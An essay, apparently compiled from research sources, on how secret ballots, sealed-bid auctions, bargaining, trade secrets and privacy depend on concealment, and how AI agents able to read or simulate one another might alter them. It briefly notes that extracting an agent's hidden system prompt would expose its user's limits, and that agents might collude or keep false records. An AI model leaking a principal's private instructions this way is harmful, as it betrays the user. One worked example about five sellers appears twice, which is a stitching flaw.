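# Human institutions that depend on concealment, and what happens to them when participants can see into one another

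## What concealment does in voting, trade and social life

Many institutions work only while their participants cannot see certain things about one another. A voter marks a ballot alone in a booth, a builder submits a bid in a sealed envelope, and a buyer doesn't reveal how much she could afford. People naturally cannot read one another's minds, and law and custom developed around that fact.

Unlike people, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user with little supervision) consist of files, which another party can in principle copy, read or run. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed trading in million-dollar assets among the jobs that groups of such agents already did, though it called these groups relatively rare. If agents came to vote, bid and bargain on people's behalf and could look inside one another, some of the old arrangements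 would presumably fail, others would carry on much as before, and a few might work better. Inspection here means one agent learning another's goals, values or plans from the inside (for example, from its code, reasoning text or instructions) or by running a copy of it. It does not include inferring them from what the other agent says or does.

### Five arrangements

A secret ballot hides how each person voted, while the totals are public. The vote stays secret permanently and from everyone, including employers, parties and the officials who count. In Britain, Epping Forest District Council's *Notification of secrecy requirements* (2024), which sets out section 66 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, warns people at the count not to look for the identifying number on the back of a ballot paper or pass on which candidate any particular paper favoured. The penalty is up to six months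 in prison. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters, also places a duty on the voter. Under its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, a ballot paper whose content she discloses should not count, although she remains free to express her view outside the polling station. She may tell people how she voted, but the rules deny her a way to prove it. The Commission's *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* explains that a voter who shows a marked ballot unduly influences others, and that the display can be a sign of vote buying.

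A sealed-bid auction briefly hides each bidder's price from rivals and, in public purchasing, from the buyer too. *Receipt and safeguarding of bids* (2026), part of the United States government's Federal Acquisition Regulation, requires bids to be kept in a locked box, a safe or a restricted electronic equivalent, and forbids anyone to open or view them before the set time. Until then, only government employees may be told how many bids have arrived and who submitted them. The opening reveals each bidder's price but normally not the costs behind it.

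Negotiators bluff to hide the worst terms they would accept, and often the alternatives they have if the talks fail. They keep this information from the other party at least until the deal is signed, and no official protects its secrecy. They also make false statements, as when a buyer who could pay more says she has reached her limit. Custom tolerates this far more readily than a lie about the goods.

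A trade secret is an idea or body of know-how, such as a recipe, a furnace setting or a list of customers, that must be kept from rivals. Employees and suppliers usually have to learn it, under a promise of confidence. The protection has no fixed term and lasts until the secret leaks, or until a competitor discovers the same thing independently or works it out by taking the product apart. With a patent, the inventor instead publishes the idea and receives an exclusive right that expires.

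Privacy norms are customs that keep facts about a person, such as illness, pay, old mistakes and religious opinions, within the setting where the person shared them. They mostly conceal these facts from third parties, since the doctor or friend already knows, and they may hold for a lifetime. Often there is no physical barrier, so the concealment depends on people declining to look. A colleague who finds a payslip on the printer, for example, is expected to turn it face down.

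### A used car and two slips of paper

Ana is selling a car and will not take less than £6,000. Ben would pay up to £8,000. These figures are their reservation values, the least a seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay. Any price between the two leaves both better off, with a total gain of £2,000 to divide. Each figure is private information, meaning something one participant knows that bears on the other's choices but that the other cannot observe.

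Now suppose each of them writes a price on a slip. If Ben's offer is at least Ana's asking price, he buys the car at the midpoint between the two; otherwise there is no sale. Ana hopes for a keen buyer and writes £7,500, while Ben hopes for a desperate seller and writes £6,800. The sale fails although both wanted it. Hammond and colleagues trace inefficiencies of this kind to a trade-off that every negotiator faces under uncertainty. A bolder demand earns more if the other side accepts it, but it is also more likely to be refused.

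An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, such that nobody would gain by changing only their own. It can still be bad for everyone involved. Both writing £7,000 is an equilibrium, because Ben would lose the car by writing less and pay more for it by writing more, while Ana would lose the sale by writing more and receive less by writing less. Ana writing £9,000 and Ben writing £5,000 is also an equilibrium. The sale fails, but neither of them can make it happen at a price they would accept by changing only their own number.

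### Four questions

The five arrangements have less in common than the word "secrecy" suggests, and four questions bring out the differences.

- What stays hidden? It may be a value (Ben's £8,000), an intention (whether a partner means to deliver), a past act (a vote, an old conviction) or an idea (a formula). Ideas are peculiar because seeing one is already most of the way to having it.
- From whom? The candidates are rivals, the counterparty, the organiser who runs the election or the auction, and third parties. The answer can reverse the rule for what looks like the same act. Citizens vote in secret so that nobody can punish them, while members of parliaments mostly vote on the record so that citizens can judge them.
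- Is secrecy optional or mandatory? Optional secrecy lets a person conceal. Mandatory secrecy also stops the person from proving the fact to anyone. An employee who may keep his salary to himself can still produce the payslip when a new employer asks for it, and if he refuses, the employer will draw conclusions. A voter under a strict ballot law has nothing to produce.
- Is inspection mutual or one-sided? If Ana alone learns Ben's limit, she can hold out for £7,990 and leave him £10 of the gain. If each can read the other, both know that a deal exists, and they still have to settle who gets what.

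### How one agent might inspect another

The most literal way to inspect an agent is to read its code, and if its whole strategy is a short program, a competent reader can establish what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models that write such programs for one another to read. It contrasts submitted code, which others can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify, with opaque neural weights. Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a neural network, and the language models behind current agents have hundreds of billions of them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress that how and why these networks work remains largely mysterious, so even the designers cannot be sure what an agent is optimising. A rival who obtained the weights would have everything that determines the agent's behaviour, but might still be unable to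 tell what its goals are.

Reasoning text is easier to read because many models write it in ordinary language before they act. A seller who obtained a buying agent's reasoning text might learn that it planned to open at £6,500 and go no higher than £8,000. But the text may omit or misstate what drove the agent's decision.

Developers and businesses also commonly give an agent instructions in a system prompt, a block of text placed ahead of anything the user types. Hadfield and Koh observe that these prompts are generally hidden. If Ben's ceiling is in his agent's prompt, anyone who extracts the prompt learns his reservation value without having to interpret the model's weights.

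The last route is simulation, which means running a copy of another agent to learn what it will do before dealing with it. This doesn't require understanding how the agent works. Ana's agent could offer the car to a copy of Ben's at £9,000, then at £8,900, and keep lowering the price until the copy accepted, all without the original knowing. Software is routinely copied. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) add in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that different people may well use copies or near-copies of the same agent, in which case each agent can learn something about the other by considering itself.

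Access of any of these kinds can be incomplete. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call it partial transparency when an agent learns something about another's program but not all of it. Their examples are an agent that others can query without seeing its weights, and a pair of agents that know only that they belong to the same model family. Such cases are likely to be more common than full access, if only because companies have commercial reasons to keep weights and prompts secret.

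### What people have had instead

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, says that programs can be fully transparent to one another in a way humans cannot. A person can't hand over a file that shows her intentions. She can describe them, but she controls what she says, so the listener has to discount it. Nor can anyone practise against a copy of a negotiator fifty times before meeting the real one. Organisations come somewhat closer to transparency, since one company can read another's bylaws, as *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out. But bylaws leave a great deal to the people who apply them, and those people's intentions are as hidden as anyone else's.

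People's conduct still reveals much of what they conceal. A bidder who sends engineers to a site three times wants the contract. A seller who refuses to let a mechanic look under the bonnet gives the buyer reason to suspect a fault. Most importantly, people meet again, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that many game theorists explain human cooperation by this repetition, since a cheat gains once and then the victim remembers. So in some arrangements inspection would only make it easier to see what people can already infer. An experienced dealer, for example, can already guess a buyer's limit fairly well. Inspection would change the ballot more fundamentally, because watching a voter's behaviour may suggest how she voted but cannot give a vote buyer the proof he would want before paying.

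Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing any private information it receives, which would make disclosure safer. People cannot reliably forget on request, and this is part of the reason they are careful about what they tell one another.

### Two opposed expectations

On one view, hidden information is mainly a source of mistrust and waste, and inspection would remove much of it. The standard case is the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Only the seller knows the car's condition. A seller with a sound car would gladly say so, but the buyer has little reason to believe her because a seller with a bad car would say the same, and so good cars go unsold. Besides the lost sales, Hammond and colleagues count the effort spent on deceiving and on detecting deception, and the fees of independent inspectors. They also cite Roger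 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that no procedure can guarantee efficient trade between a buyer and a seller who each have a hidden valuation, and work by James Fearon and others that explains some avoidable wars in similar terms. Since these failures come from incentives, cleverer negotiators will not necessarily avoid them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, names hidden information as a prime cause of failed cooperation and treats the possible transparency of software as a promising remedy.

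Hidden intentions do similar damage, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give a numerical example. Two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to spend. Each values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. But a fund that cleans its own streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so both clean streets. If AI programs managed the money and could read each other, either fund could make its climate gift conditional on seeing that the other will give too. The funds could then reach the better outcome without having to trust each other.

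The opposite expectation is that some cooperation exists only because the parties cannot see everything. Vote buying is unattractive when the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. Neighbours with incompatible opinions run a school together because they don't have to hear everything the others believe. A firm spends years developing a process because competitors will not be able to copy it right away. Ignorance can even protect the ignorant person, since a robber gains little by threatening a night clerk who does not know the combination of the safe. Hadfield and Koh apply this idea, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, when they suggest that an AI agent might gain by choosing not to record something.

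Another objection is that bidders who could read one another's plans might cooperate very well at the buyer's expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who mostly write in favour of cooperation, acknowledge that people generally want firms to compete on price. Duclaux and colleagues go further and treat the extra cooperation that transparency produced in their experiments as a model of collusion.

The four questions narrow this disagreement somewhat. With the sound car and the two funds, the party with something to hide would gladly reveal it if the other side could believe what it saw, and no outsider would lose by it. The secret ballot and the sealed bid exist because a vote buyer, a vindictive employer or a cartel would misuse the information. Bluffing fits neither description well. It prevents some deals that both parties wanted, but it is also why Ben does not always pay £7,990.

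### Where evidence can come from

No society has let its members inspect one another, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has a different gap. Formal models can cover complete inspection and show which assumptions produce which result, but not how often those assumptions hold. The results also depend on the game. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that simulation can help both sides where mistrust is the only obstacle, but that in other settings it leaves both worse off.

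Historical cases involve real stakes and whole populations. Countries adopted the secret ballot, committees made their meetings public, and regulators forced firms to publish prices. But other things usually changed at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate, and people could see only a vote, a speech or a price, not the thinking that led to it. Experiments with people address the first problem by randomly assigning who sees what, but they are usually short and involve small sums. They also share the second problem, since participants can see only one another's choices, earnings or faces.

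Some software already exposes plans before they are carried out. Public blockchains can show a pending trade to strangers in time for them to profit from it. Their behavior is good evidence of what self-interested parties do when they can see someone's plan, but the plan is a single order and reveals little about the goals of whoever placed it.

Only experiments with AI agents involve full inspection, in which one agent reads another's program or instructions. Most of them use simple games with artificial payoffs, and the models change within months. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that mutual transparency between agents had yet to find practical applications, and that nobody had yet studied the ability to read or simulate a counterpart in real-world strategic agents.

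## Models of voting and disclosure: why being able to prove something can hurt

Being able to prove how they voted can hurt voters, even though people usually gain by being able to prove things. A borrower with a bank statement, for example, gets a cheaper loan, and a seller with a mechanic's report gets a better price for a sound car. Most later work on why voting is different starts from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) argues that the secret ballot protects the voter by taking away his power to show anyone how he voted, so nobody can usefully pay or threaten him.

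### A voter with nothing to show

Suppose a landlord tells a tenant to vote for his candidate or leave the farm. If she can prove how she voted, he can evict her only if she disobeyed, so she has a strong reason to obey. If she can't, she will claim to have obeyed either way, and he learns nothing from the claim. He may still evict her, but his decision can't depend on her vote. Since both of them know this, she can vote as she likes and he has little reason to make the threat. A bribe fails in the same way, because the buyer would be paying for a claim the seller can make however she voted.

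Schelling saw that threats can be much larger than bribes. A briber normally has to pay for the votes he buys, which limits what he will offer. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so there may be no limit to the violence a voter could be threatened with. *Land and Power* models employers who control their workers' votes by threatening to withdraw the benefits of the job, and tests the model on Chile's 1958 ballot reform.

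The protection disappears if secrecy is optional. Suppose the law let the tenant vote in private but also let her take home a stamped copy of her ballot. The landlord would ask to see the copy, and he would take a refusal to mean that she had voted against his wishes. She needs what VotingWorks' *The Secret Ballot* describes as plausible deniability, which means that she can claim any vote and be believable, even when the claim is false.

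Optional proof can sometimes help the person who holds it, though. Schelling describes a New York suburb where some motorists carried a club card. When a policeman arrested one of them, the driver showed the card and paid a bribe, and the officer knew from the card that he would keep quiet. The card helped the driver because he showed it only after the arrest. If the police could have recognised members on the road, they would have targeted them for bribes. The tenant's position is worse than the motorist's because the landlord can punish her for showing nothing.

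Real markets for votes offer only weak evidence on how much of this matters. A Minnesota teenager offered his vote on eBay for a minimum of $10 and got no bids. The economist Steven Levitt concluded that a single vote is worth close to nothing because it will almost certainly not decide a presidential election. Benlog's *Understanding the Freakonomics of the Secret Ballot* (2008) objected that Levitt had missed the key point, which was that the seller could never have proved he voted as promised. Either explanation could account for the lack of bids, and so could the fact that the sale was a felony.

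The secret ballot's protection also has gaps. Some people who take money feel bound to vote as they promised, as Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) points out. A buyer can also still see whether people vote, so he can pay his own supporters to turn out or the other side's supporters to stay at home, as New York politicians began to do after the secret ballot arrived. Johnson and Orr, in *Should Secret Voting Be Mandatory?*, therefore want the law to make voting compulsory as well as secret. And voters have to believe that their ballots are secret. A tenant who suspects that the landlord has a friend among the counters may well vote as if the landlord were watching.

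### A bribe that costs almost nothing

Schelling's voter faces the buyer alone. Visible votes can do more harm in a group, because the buyer can make each member's reward depend on how the others vote. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines three neighbours who own a green together and a developer who wants to build on it. Suppose each neighbour would lose 10 if the sale went through, and two yes votes would pass it. Without bribes, all three would vote no.

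Before the vote, the developer makes each neighbour the same promise. He will pay 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, meaning that the motion would have failed without it, and 0.01 for any other yes vote. One neighbour's results then look like this:

| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | Motion fails: 0 | Motion fails: 0.01 |
| One yes, one no | Motion fails: 0 | Motion passes on her vote: −10 + 11 = 1 |
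| Both yes | Motion passes: −10 | Motion passes anyway: −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 |

Voting yes is better for her in every row, so she doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Her neighbours face the same payoffs, so all three vote yes. Because two votes would have been enough, no single vote was decisive, and nobody earns the 11. The developer pays 0.03 in total, and the three voters lose 30 between them. He would win the vote even if the land were worth only 1 to him.

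Talking beforehand does not help the neighbours, because each would still gain by breaking an agreement to vote no. A single owner would be harder to corrupt than the three together, because her vote always decides and she would want more than 10 for it. A unanimity rule has the same effect on the group, since it makes every yes vote decisive, and the developer's promise would then cost him 33.

The scheme works only if the developer can see how each neighbour voted. In the published version, Dal Bó (2007) lists as a key condition that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from the rest. Under a secret ballot the developer sees only whether the motion passed, and the cheapest promise he can rely on is to pay two neighbours slightly more than 10 each if it does. Secrecy thus raises the price from 0.03 to a little over 20, but it doesn't rule out corruption, because a developer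 who stands to gain 25 would still pay that and the neighbours would still lose 30.

The price also depends on how complex the offers can be. If votes are visible but the developer can only make simple offers of a fixed sum for a yes vote, whatever the others do, Dal Bó again finds a price of just over 20. He thinks this restriction is realistic in many cases, because a complicated illegal promise is hard to communicate quickly and safely. But simple offers can be cheaper when members don't know one another's losses. In an example in *Buying voters* (2024), three members decide separately whether to accept a fixed bribe. If their losses could be anything from 0 to 10, an offer of about 3 to each leaves only one equilibrium, in which all of them accept. Each member expects the others to accept, so her own vote is unlikely to change the result and she takes the money too.

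Public votes can be the better choice for a committee of elected representatives, because constituents can punish those who vote badly. Suppose that each of three representatives loses 10 if a bad law passes and also values her seat. Constituents remove only those who voted yes if votes are public, but remove everyone if votes are secret, because they cannot tell who voted yes. Under Dal Bó's formulas, if the seat is worth 5, bribing the committee costs about 15 with public votes and 30 with secret ones. If the seat is worth 30, it costs about 80 either way, but public votes also let honest members keep their seats. This fits the familiar practice of holding secret elections and recording parliamentary votes, but only where constituents can recognise a bad law. If they reward the wrong votes, Dal Bó prefers secrecy for representatives too.

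### What a voting system has to prevent

Cryptographers who design electronic elections have turned Schelling's requirement into definitions. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* (Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan, 2015) begins with privacy, which means that the system does not reveal how a particular person voted. A private system may still let the voter prove her own vote. Receipt-freeness, which Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced in 1994, requires that she gain no information she could use to prove her vote to anyone.

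Suppose a website publishes every ballot in encrypted form, which keeps the votes private. If a voter's computer keeps the random number used to encrypt her ballot, she can give that number to a vote buyer. The buyer can then encrypt the agreed vote with it and check that the result matches the published ballot, so the number serves as a receipt. Designers often run into this problem because they also want voters to be able to confirm that the system recorded and counted their votes correctly, and a careless way of confirming this gives voters proof of how they voted, which they can sell.

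In 2005, Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson set a stricter standard, coercion-resistance. It requires that a voter be unable to prove how she voted even if she cooperates with a coercer, who may give her orders before, during and after the vote. Tabatabaei and colleagues explain informally that she must always have a way to vote as she intends while appearing to meet all his demands. A coercer might, for instance, demand her password and cast the vote himself. Even a system without receipts could fail this test. A coercion-resistant system might let her give him a false password that seems to work, in which case her freedom depends on deceiving him convincingly.

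### How silence becomes an admission

Outside elections, the law seldom forbids people to prove facts about themselves, and they can usually choose to say nothing. Under some conditions, however, others read silence as bad news, which makes voluntary disclosure compulsory in effect. This is called unravelling. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, trace the argument to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

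Suppose five sellers have goods with qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each seller can prove the quality at no cost, and none can fake a proof. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) noted that true claims are easier to prove than false ones. A healthy person can call on a reputable doctor and a firm can open its audited books, but a liar has no comparable evidence.

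Suppose five sellers have goods worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can prove what theirs is worth. If all of them stay silent, buyers expect the average and pay 60. The sellers at 80 and 100 can get more by showing their proof, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent seller has 20, 40 or 60, and they pay 40. The seller at 60 therefore reveals too, which lowers the average of the remaining two to 30. That gives the seller at 40 a reason to reveal, after which buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has 20.

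Compared with a world in which nobody could prove anything, the top two sellers gain 40 and 20, and the bottom two lose the same amounts. Buyers learn what they are getting, which helps them if they would otherwise choose badly. Neither of the bottom two could have avoided the loss, since the seller at 40 would get even less by staying silent and the seller at 20 gets 20 whatever he does.

*Unraveling Privacy* (2011), by the legal scholar Scott Peppet, applies this reasoning to personal data. A careful driver has a reason to let an insurer monitor her car in return for a discount, and a healthy applicant has a reason to volunteer medical records. As more people with good records do this, companies can treat those who refuse as bad risks. Consent is then a weak safeguard, because each person who willingly discloses leaves those who still refuse worse off.

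The cost of proof is one of several things that can stop the process. If proof costs 15, the sellers at 100, 80 and 60 still buy it, but the seller at 40 would be left with 25, less than the 30 he gets by staying silent, so he and the seller at 20 stay hidden. The seller at 60 is also worse off, because he nets 45 and would have earned 60 if proof had never existed.

Doubt about whether proof exists protects people more broadly. Suppose there are two sellers at each quality, and only one of each pair has a certificate. Buyers then know that some silent sellers have excellent goods. Certified sellers at 60 and above still reveal their quality, but the average among silent sellers settles at about 51, so certified sellers at 20 and 40 do better by staying silent. The process also requires buyers to infer low quality from silence, which participants in laboratory tests do not always do.

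Shishkin and colleagues examine another barrier, which arises when the recipient of the information has only a few possible responses. In a version of their example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes an expensive bundle. She takes it if she expects a quality of at least 75. A seller whose product is above 50 can prove only that much. The buyer then expects 75 and buys, and the best sellers gain nothing by being more precise. Sellers with products between 50 and 75 make sales they would have lost under full disclosure. A short list of choices permits concealment without guaranteeing it, however, because full disclosure is also an equilibrium of such games.

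Legislators can ban employers from asking about an illness, but a healthy applicant can still mention her health, and employers can again draw conclusions from the others' silence. To stop that, the law would have to bar applicants from offering proof or employers from using it. Secret ballot rules take the first approach and bar voters from offering proof of how they voted.

### The case for answering for one's vote

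John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot for most voters in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), although he had once supported it. He held that a vote is a public trust. The voter owes the public his honest opinion of the common good and has no more right than a juror to decide for his private advantage. Mill thought coercion by landlords and employers had been the main evil thirty years earlier, but that the voter's own selfishness had since become the greater one, and that secrecy let him indulge it without shame. He also expected people with unpopular opinions to think harder if they had to defend them in public.

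The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit gave the argument a modern form in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). Like Levitt, they start from the fact that one vote almost never changes a large election. A voter therefore has little practical reason to vote even for her own interests, and in the booth she can indulge a whim, a prejudice or a grudge without consequence to herself. But she does care what the people around her think. If friends and colleagues could see her vote, she would want to be able to justify it, and in a society of mixed opinions "it suits me" would not satisfy many of them.

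Under their proposal, several voters would be in the polling station at once, and each would enter a different booth depending on the candidate they supported. Nobody would keep a record. But they would not let anyone choose secrecy, partly because the lazy and the timid would choose it and partly because asking people how they voted would then remain rude. Like Schelling, they conclude that the rule has to bind everyone.

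Brennan and Pettit answer the bribery objection by arguing that a large electorate has too many votes for anyone to buy. Dal Bó's example makes this less reassuring, since his developer buys a majority for almost nothing. But voters must believe that he could pay if he had to. With three neighbours he needs 22 in reserve, in case exactly two vote yes. In a national election he would need enough to pay about half the voters, and witnesses in every polling station, so Brennan and Pettit may well be right about large elections, though not for the reasons they give. They expect law, public scandal and organised counterweights such as unions to restrain employers and landlords. They admit that secrecy probably gives distinctive protection against intimidation, and would keep it in places like the Northern Ireland of that time.

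The political theorist Bernard Manin replied, in *Why Open Voting in General Elections Is Undesirable* (2015), that voters would answer to the few people with the most power over their daily lives rather than to the public at large. He observes that people would check on relatives, colleagues and neighbours, not strangers. Brennan and Pettit welcome pressure from acquaintances because they expect it to come from many directions. That is plausible for someone with varied friends and a secure job, but much less so for a worker in a company town. Brennan and Pettit also cite evidence that Americans, voting in secret, already judged governments more by the national economy than by their own finances, which suggests that open voting would have less selfishness to correct than Mill feared.

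Other objections to open voting do not depend on coercion. Seglow's *Against the Secret Ballot* lists the shame of people who cannot defend their choice and the distortion when they vote for whatever is socially acceptable. In a discussion of Crooked Timber's *Secret Ballots* (2006), Tom Hurka suggested that requiring people to vote openly would also reduce turnout. Lever's *Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007) argues that even a society free of bribery and threats should keep the secret ballot, because privacy is central to democratic citizenship.

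Openness lets people find their allies, which is hard to do under secrecy. Theuns (2017), in *Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and the Secret Ballot*, finds this argument among the Chartists, the British working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s, some of whom wanted open voting so that the oppressed could see who was on their side. Schelling also noticed that opponents of segregation in the American South might never learn how many of them there were, because speaking up carried penalties. Vermeule (2015), in *Open-Secret Voting*, suggests that a group might hold both an open and a secret vote and use one as a second opinion on the other.

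### When the voter is a program

A person leaves the polling booth with a memory that nobody else can read. An AI agent that voted for her, or helped her decide, might leave behind reasoning text and instructions, which a vote buyer could ask for. He could also ask for a copy of the agent, give it the ballot paper and see what it chose. Access to the records or the copy would weaken the ballot's protection, and a reliable record or an exact copy could serve as a receipt. To be coercion-resistant, the agent would need to be able to produce a convincing false record, but then its records could no longer assure a used-car buyer that the car it was selling was sound.

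Software would also remove some of the practical obstacles to Dal Bó's bribe. People may find a promise about decisive votes hard to follow and harder to trust, whereas a program can read the conditions and perhaps verify that the money is there. But if group members could inspect one another, they might be better able to resist bribery. Dal Bó shows that members can make their group as expensive to buy as they like by agreeing to penalise yes voters, provided they have the money and a way to enforce the agreement. Agents that could read one another's programs might achieve the same result by each voting no if the others are committed to voting no. The neighbours are safest if they can see one another's commitments but the developer cannot see their votes.

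How much an agent's silence reveals depends largely on what the agent can prove. As long as nobody can reliably read goals from a network's weights, an agent that says nothing about its goals may have no proof to offer, so its silence means little. Better tools for reading weights would remove that excuse. An agent might delete its records, but if most agents kept theirs, others would reasonably suspect the one that had none. Being unable to prove her vote protects a voter because the rules impose that inability on everyone. An agent that could prove its inner state but preferred not to would face the same pressure as the tenant with a stamped copy of her ballot.

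## Models of auctions, bargaining and ideas: who gains when values become visible

Voters need secrecy because somebody might pay or punish them, whereas buyers and sellers hide their values because the other side would use the information to move the price in its favor. How much they lose when their values become visible depends on who sees them, as an auction with two bidders shows.

### Two bidders for one plot of land

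Clara and Dan want the same plot of land. Its value to each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in millions of pounds, and knowing one value doesn't help in guessing the other. In a first-price sealed auction, each submits one bid, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays that bid.

If values are hidden, Clara and Dan each bid half of what the plot is worth to them. Suppose Dan does this and the plot is worth v to Clara. If she bids b, she wins whenever Dan's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b, and winning gains her v − b. Her expected gain is 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. The same reasoning applies to Dan, so bidding half is an equilibrium. Two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, so the higher value averages 2/3. The seller receives half of that value, so revenue averages 1/3.

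If both bidders can see both values, and the plot is worth 0.9 to Clara and 0.6 to Dan, she bids just over 0.6 and wins, because Dan would lose money by going higher. The seller gets the lower of the two values, which also averages 1/3. The general result is called revenue equivalence. If bidders don't mind risk and their values come independently from the same distribution, every auction that always awards the item to the bidder with the highest value, and leaves a bidder with the lowest possible value nothing, raises the same revenue on average. Individual sales can still turn out very differently. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the seller gets 0.45 if the values are hidden and 0.8 if the bidders can see them. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, she still gets 0.45 if they are hidden, but only 0.1 if they are visible.

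The result changes if only one bidder can look. Suppose a clerk shows Dan Clara's bid before the deadline and Dan may beat it by a penny, which he will do whenever the plot is worth more to him than her bid. Clara then wins only if his value is below b, which has probability b, so her expected gain is b(v − b). Her best bid is again v/2, so it makes no difference whether she knows about the clerk. The winner pays Clara's bid or a penny more, so the price averages about 1/4. Dan also wins some auctions in which Clara values the plot more. If it is worth 0.8 to her and 0.5 to him, he sees her bid of 0.4 and beats it. This happens whenever his value lies between v/2 and v, which has probability v/2, or a quarter on average.

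| Who can see what | Seller | Clara | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values hidden | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Both bidders see both values | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Dan sees Clara's bid and may beat it | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.292 | 0.625 |
| Seller sees both values and makes a final offer | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

Dan gains less from the leak than Clara and the seller lose in total. The locked bid box in American public purchasing guards against this kind of leak.

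Dan's advantage depends on the auction's format. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Clara's bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can do no better than bid her true value, whatever she knows about Dan. Kim and Che (2004), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, studied bidders who know the values of some rivals but not of others. In the second-price auction this knowledge changes nothing. In the first-price auction they found that it lowers the seller's revenue and leaves the bidders better off, and that the item sometimes goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most. A bidder who knows that her neighbour's value is just below her own has to bid high. If it is far below, she can bid low, but a stranger whose value lies between theirs may then outbid her. The seller would not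 lose revenue if the bidders knew all their rivals' values.

### When the seller can see

In the last row of the table, the seller sees both values and offers the plot to the bidder who values it more, at a take-it-or-leave-it price slightly below that bidder's value. The bidder accepts because refusing would leave them with nothing. The seller's average revenue is then the average of the higher value, 2/3.

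Some of that gain comes from the power to set terms. A seller who can't see the bidders' values can still announce a minimum price, and the best minimum here is 1/2. In an open ascending auction with that minimum, both values exceed it a quarter of the time, and the price then averages 2/3. Half of the time only one value exceeds it, and the price is 1/2. Her revenue averages 5/12, compared with 4/12 without a minimum and 8/12 if she can see the values, so seeing the values accounts for a quarter of a million of her gain.

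The 1/3 that Clara and Dan share in the ordinary auction is an information rent, a gain they keep only because the seller does not know their values. They therefore keep it even when they can see each other's values. Nothing is wasted if the seller takes the rent, because the plot still goes to the bidder who values it most, and taxpayers might welcome it if the seller were a public authority. But bidders who expect to keep nothing have no reason to pay for a survey of the land before they bid.

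Sellers can also misuse bids while appearing to follow the rules. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) give the example of a bidder who offers $100 in a second-price auction and is billed $99. The winner cannot tell whether a rival bid $99 or the auctioneer made that bid up. They cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by cheating in a way that no bidder could detect from their own dealings with the auctioneer.

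A first-price sealed auction passes this test because the winner's payment depends only on the winner's own bid. An ascending auction passes too, because an auctioneer who invents bids risks driving the real bidder away. Akbarpour and Li prove that, among the auctions that raise the most revenue and charge only the winner, none is credible while also having everyone bid just once and making it always safe to bid one's true value. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that when the seller also has a private cost, even the best first-price auction stops being credible, although an ascending auction still works.

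Akbarpour and Li note that their problem would disappear if all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same time. Bidders would get the same assurance, without showing their bids to anyone, if they could read the program that runs the auction and be sure that it was the one running. But letting the organiser or a rival inspect the bidders would cause the harm shown in the table.

### Cartels that prefer not to know

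Clara and Dan might also stop competing and agree to bid almost nothing. The usual view is that such agreements last longer if members can watch one another, because they can catch cheats. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, accept that information helps a cartel detect cheating and fit its prices to the market, but add that it also helps each member work out when and where cheating would be profitable.

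They illustrate the danger with two traders who must each fill a cart with either ice cream or umbrellas before going to the park. Say the right goods for the weather earn 12 for a lone seller and 8 in total if both traders bring them, and the wrong goods earn nothing. Without a forecast, one trader brings ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects to earn 6. With a forecast, both bring whatever the weather calls for, customers pay less, and each trader earns only 4.

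Some cartels have hidden their members' individual sales from one another. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator, and each firm secretly typed in its sales, so that everyone saw the total but nobody saw a competitor's figure. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that such privacy can help a cartel whose firms divide the market into home territories. Each firm can notice a competitor selling in its own territory and can set its prices there without knowing demand elsewhere, so detailed figures would mostly help it choose which other territory to enter. They also find that full transparency is best for the cartel in other settings, including some standard models of competition.

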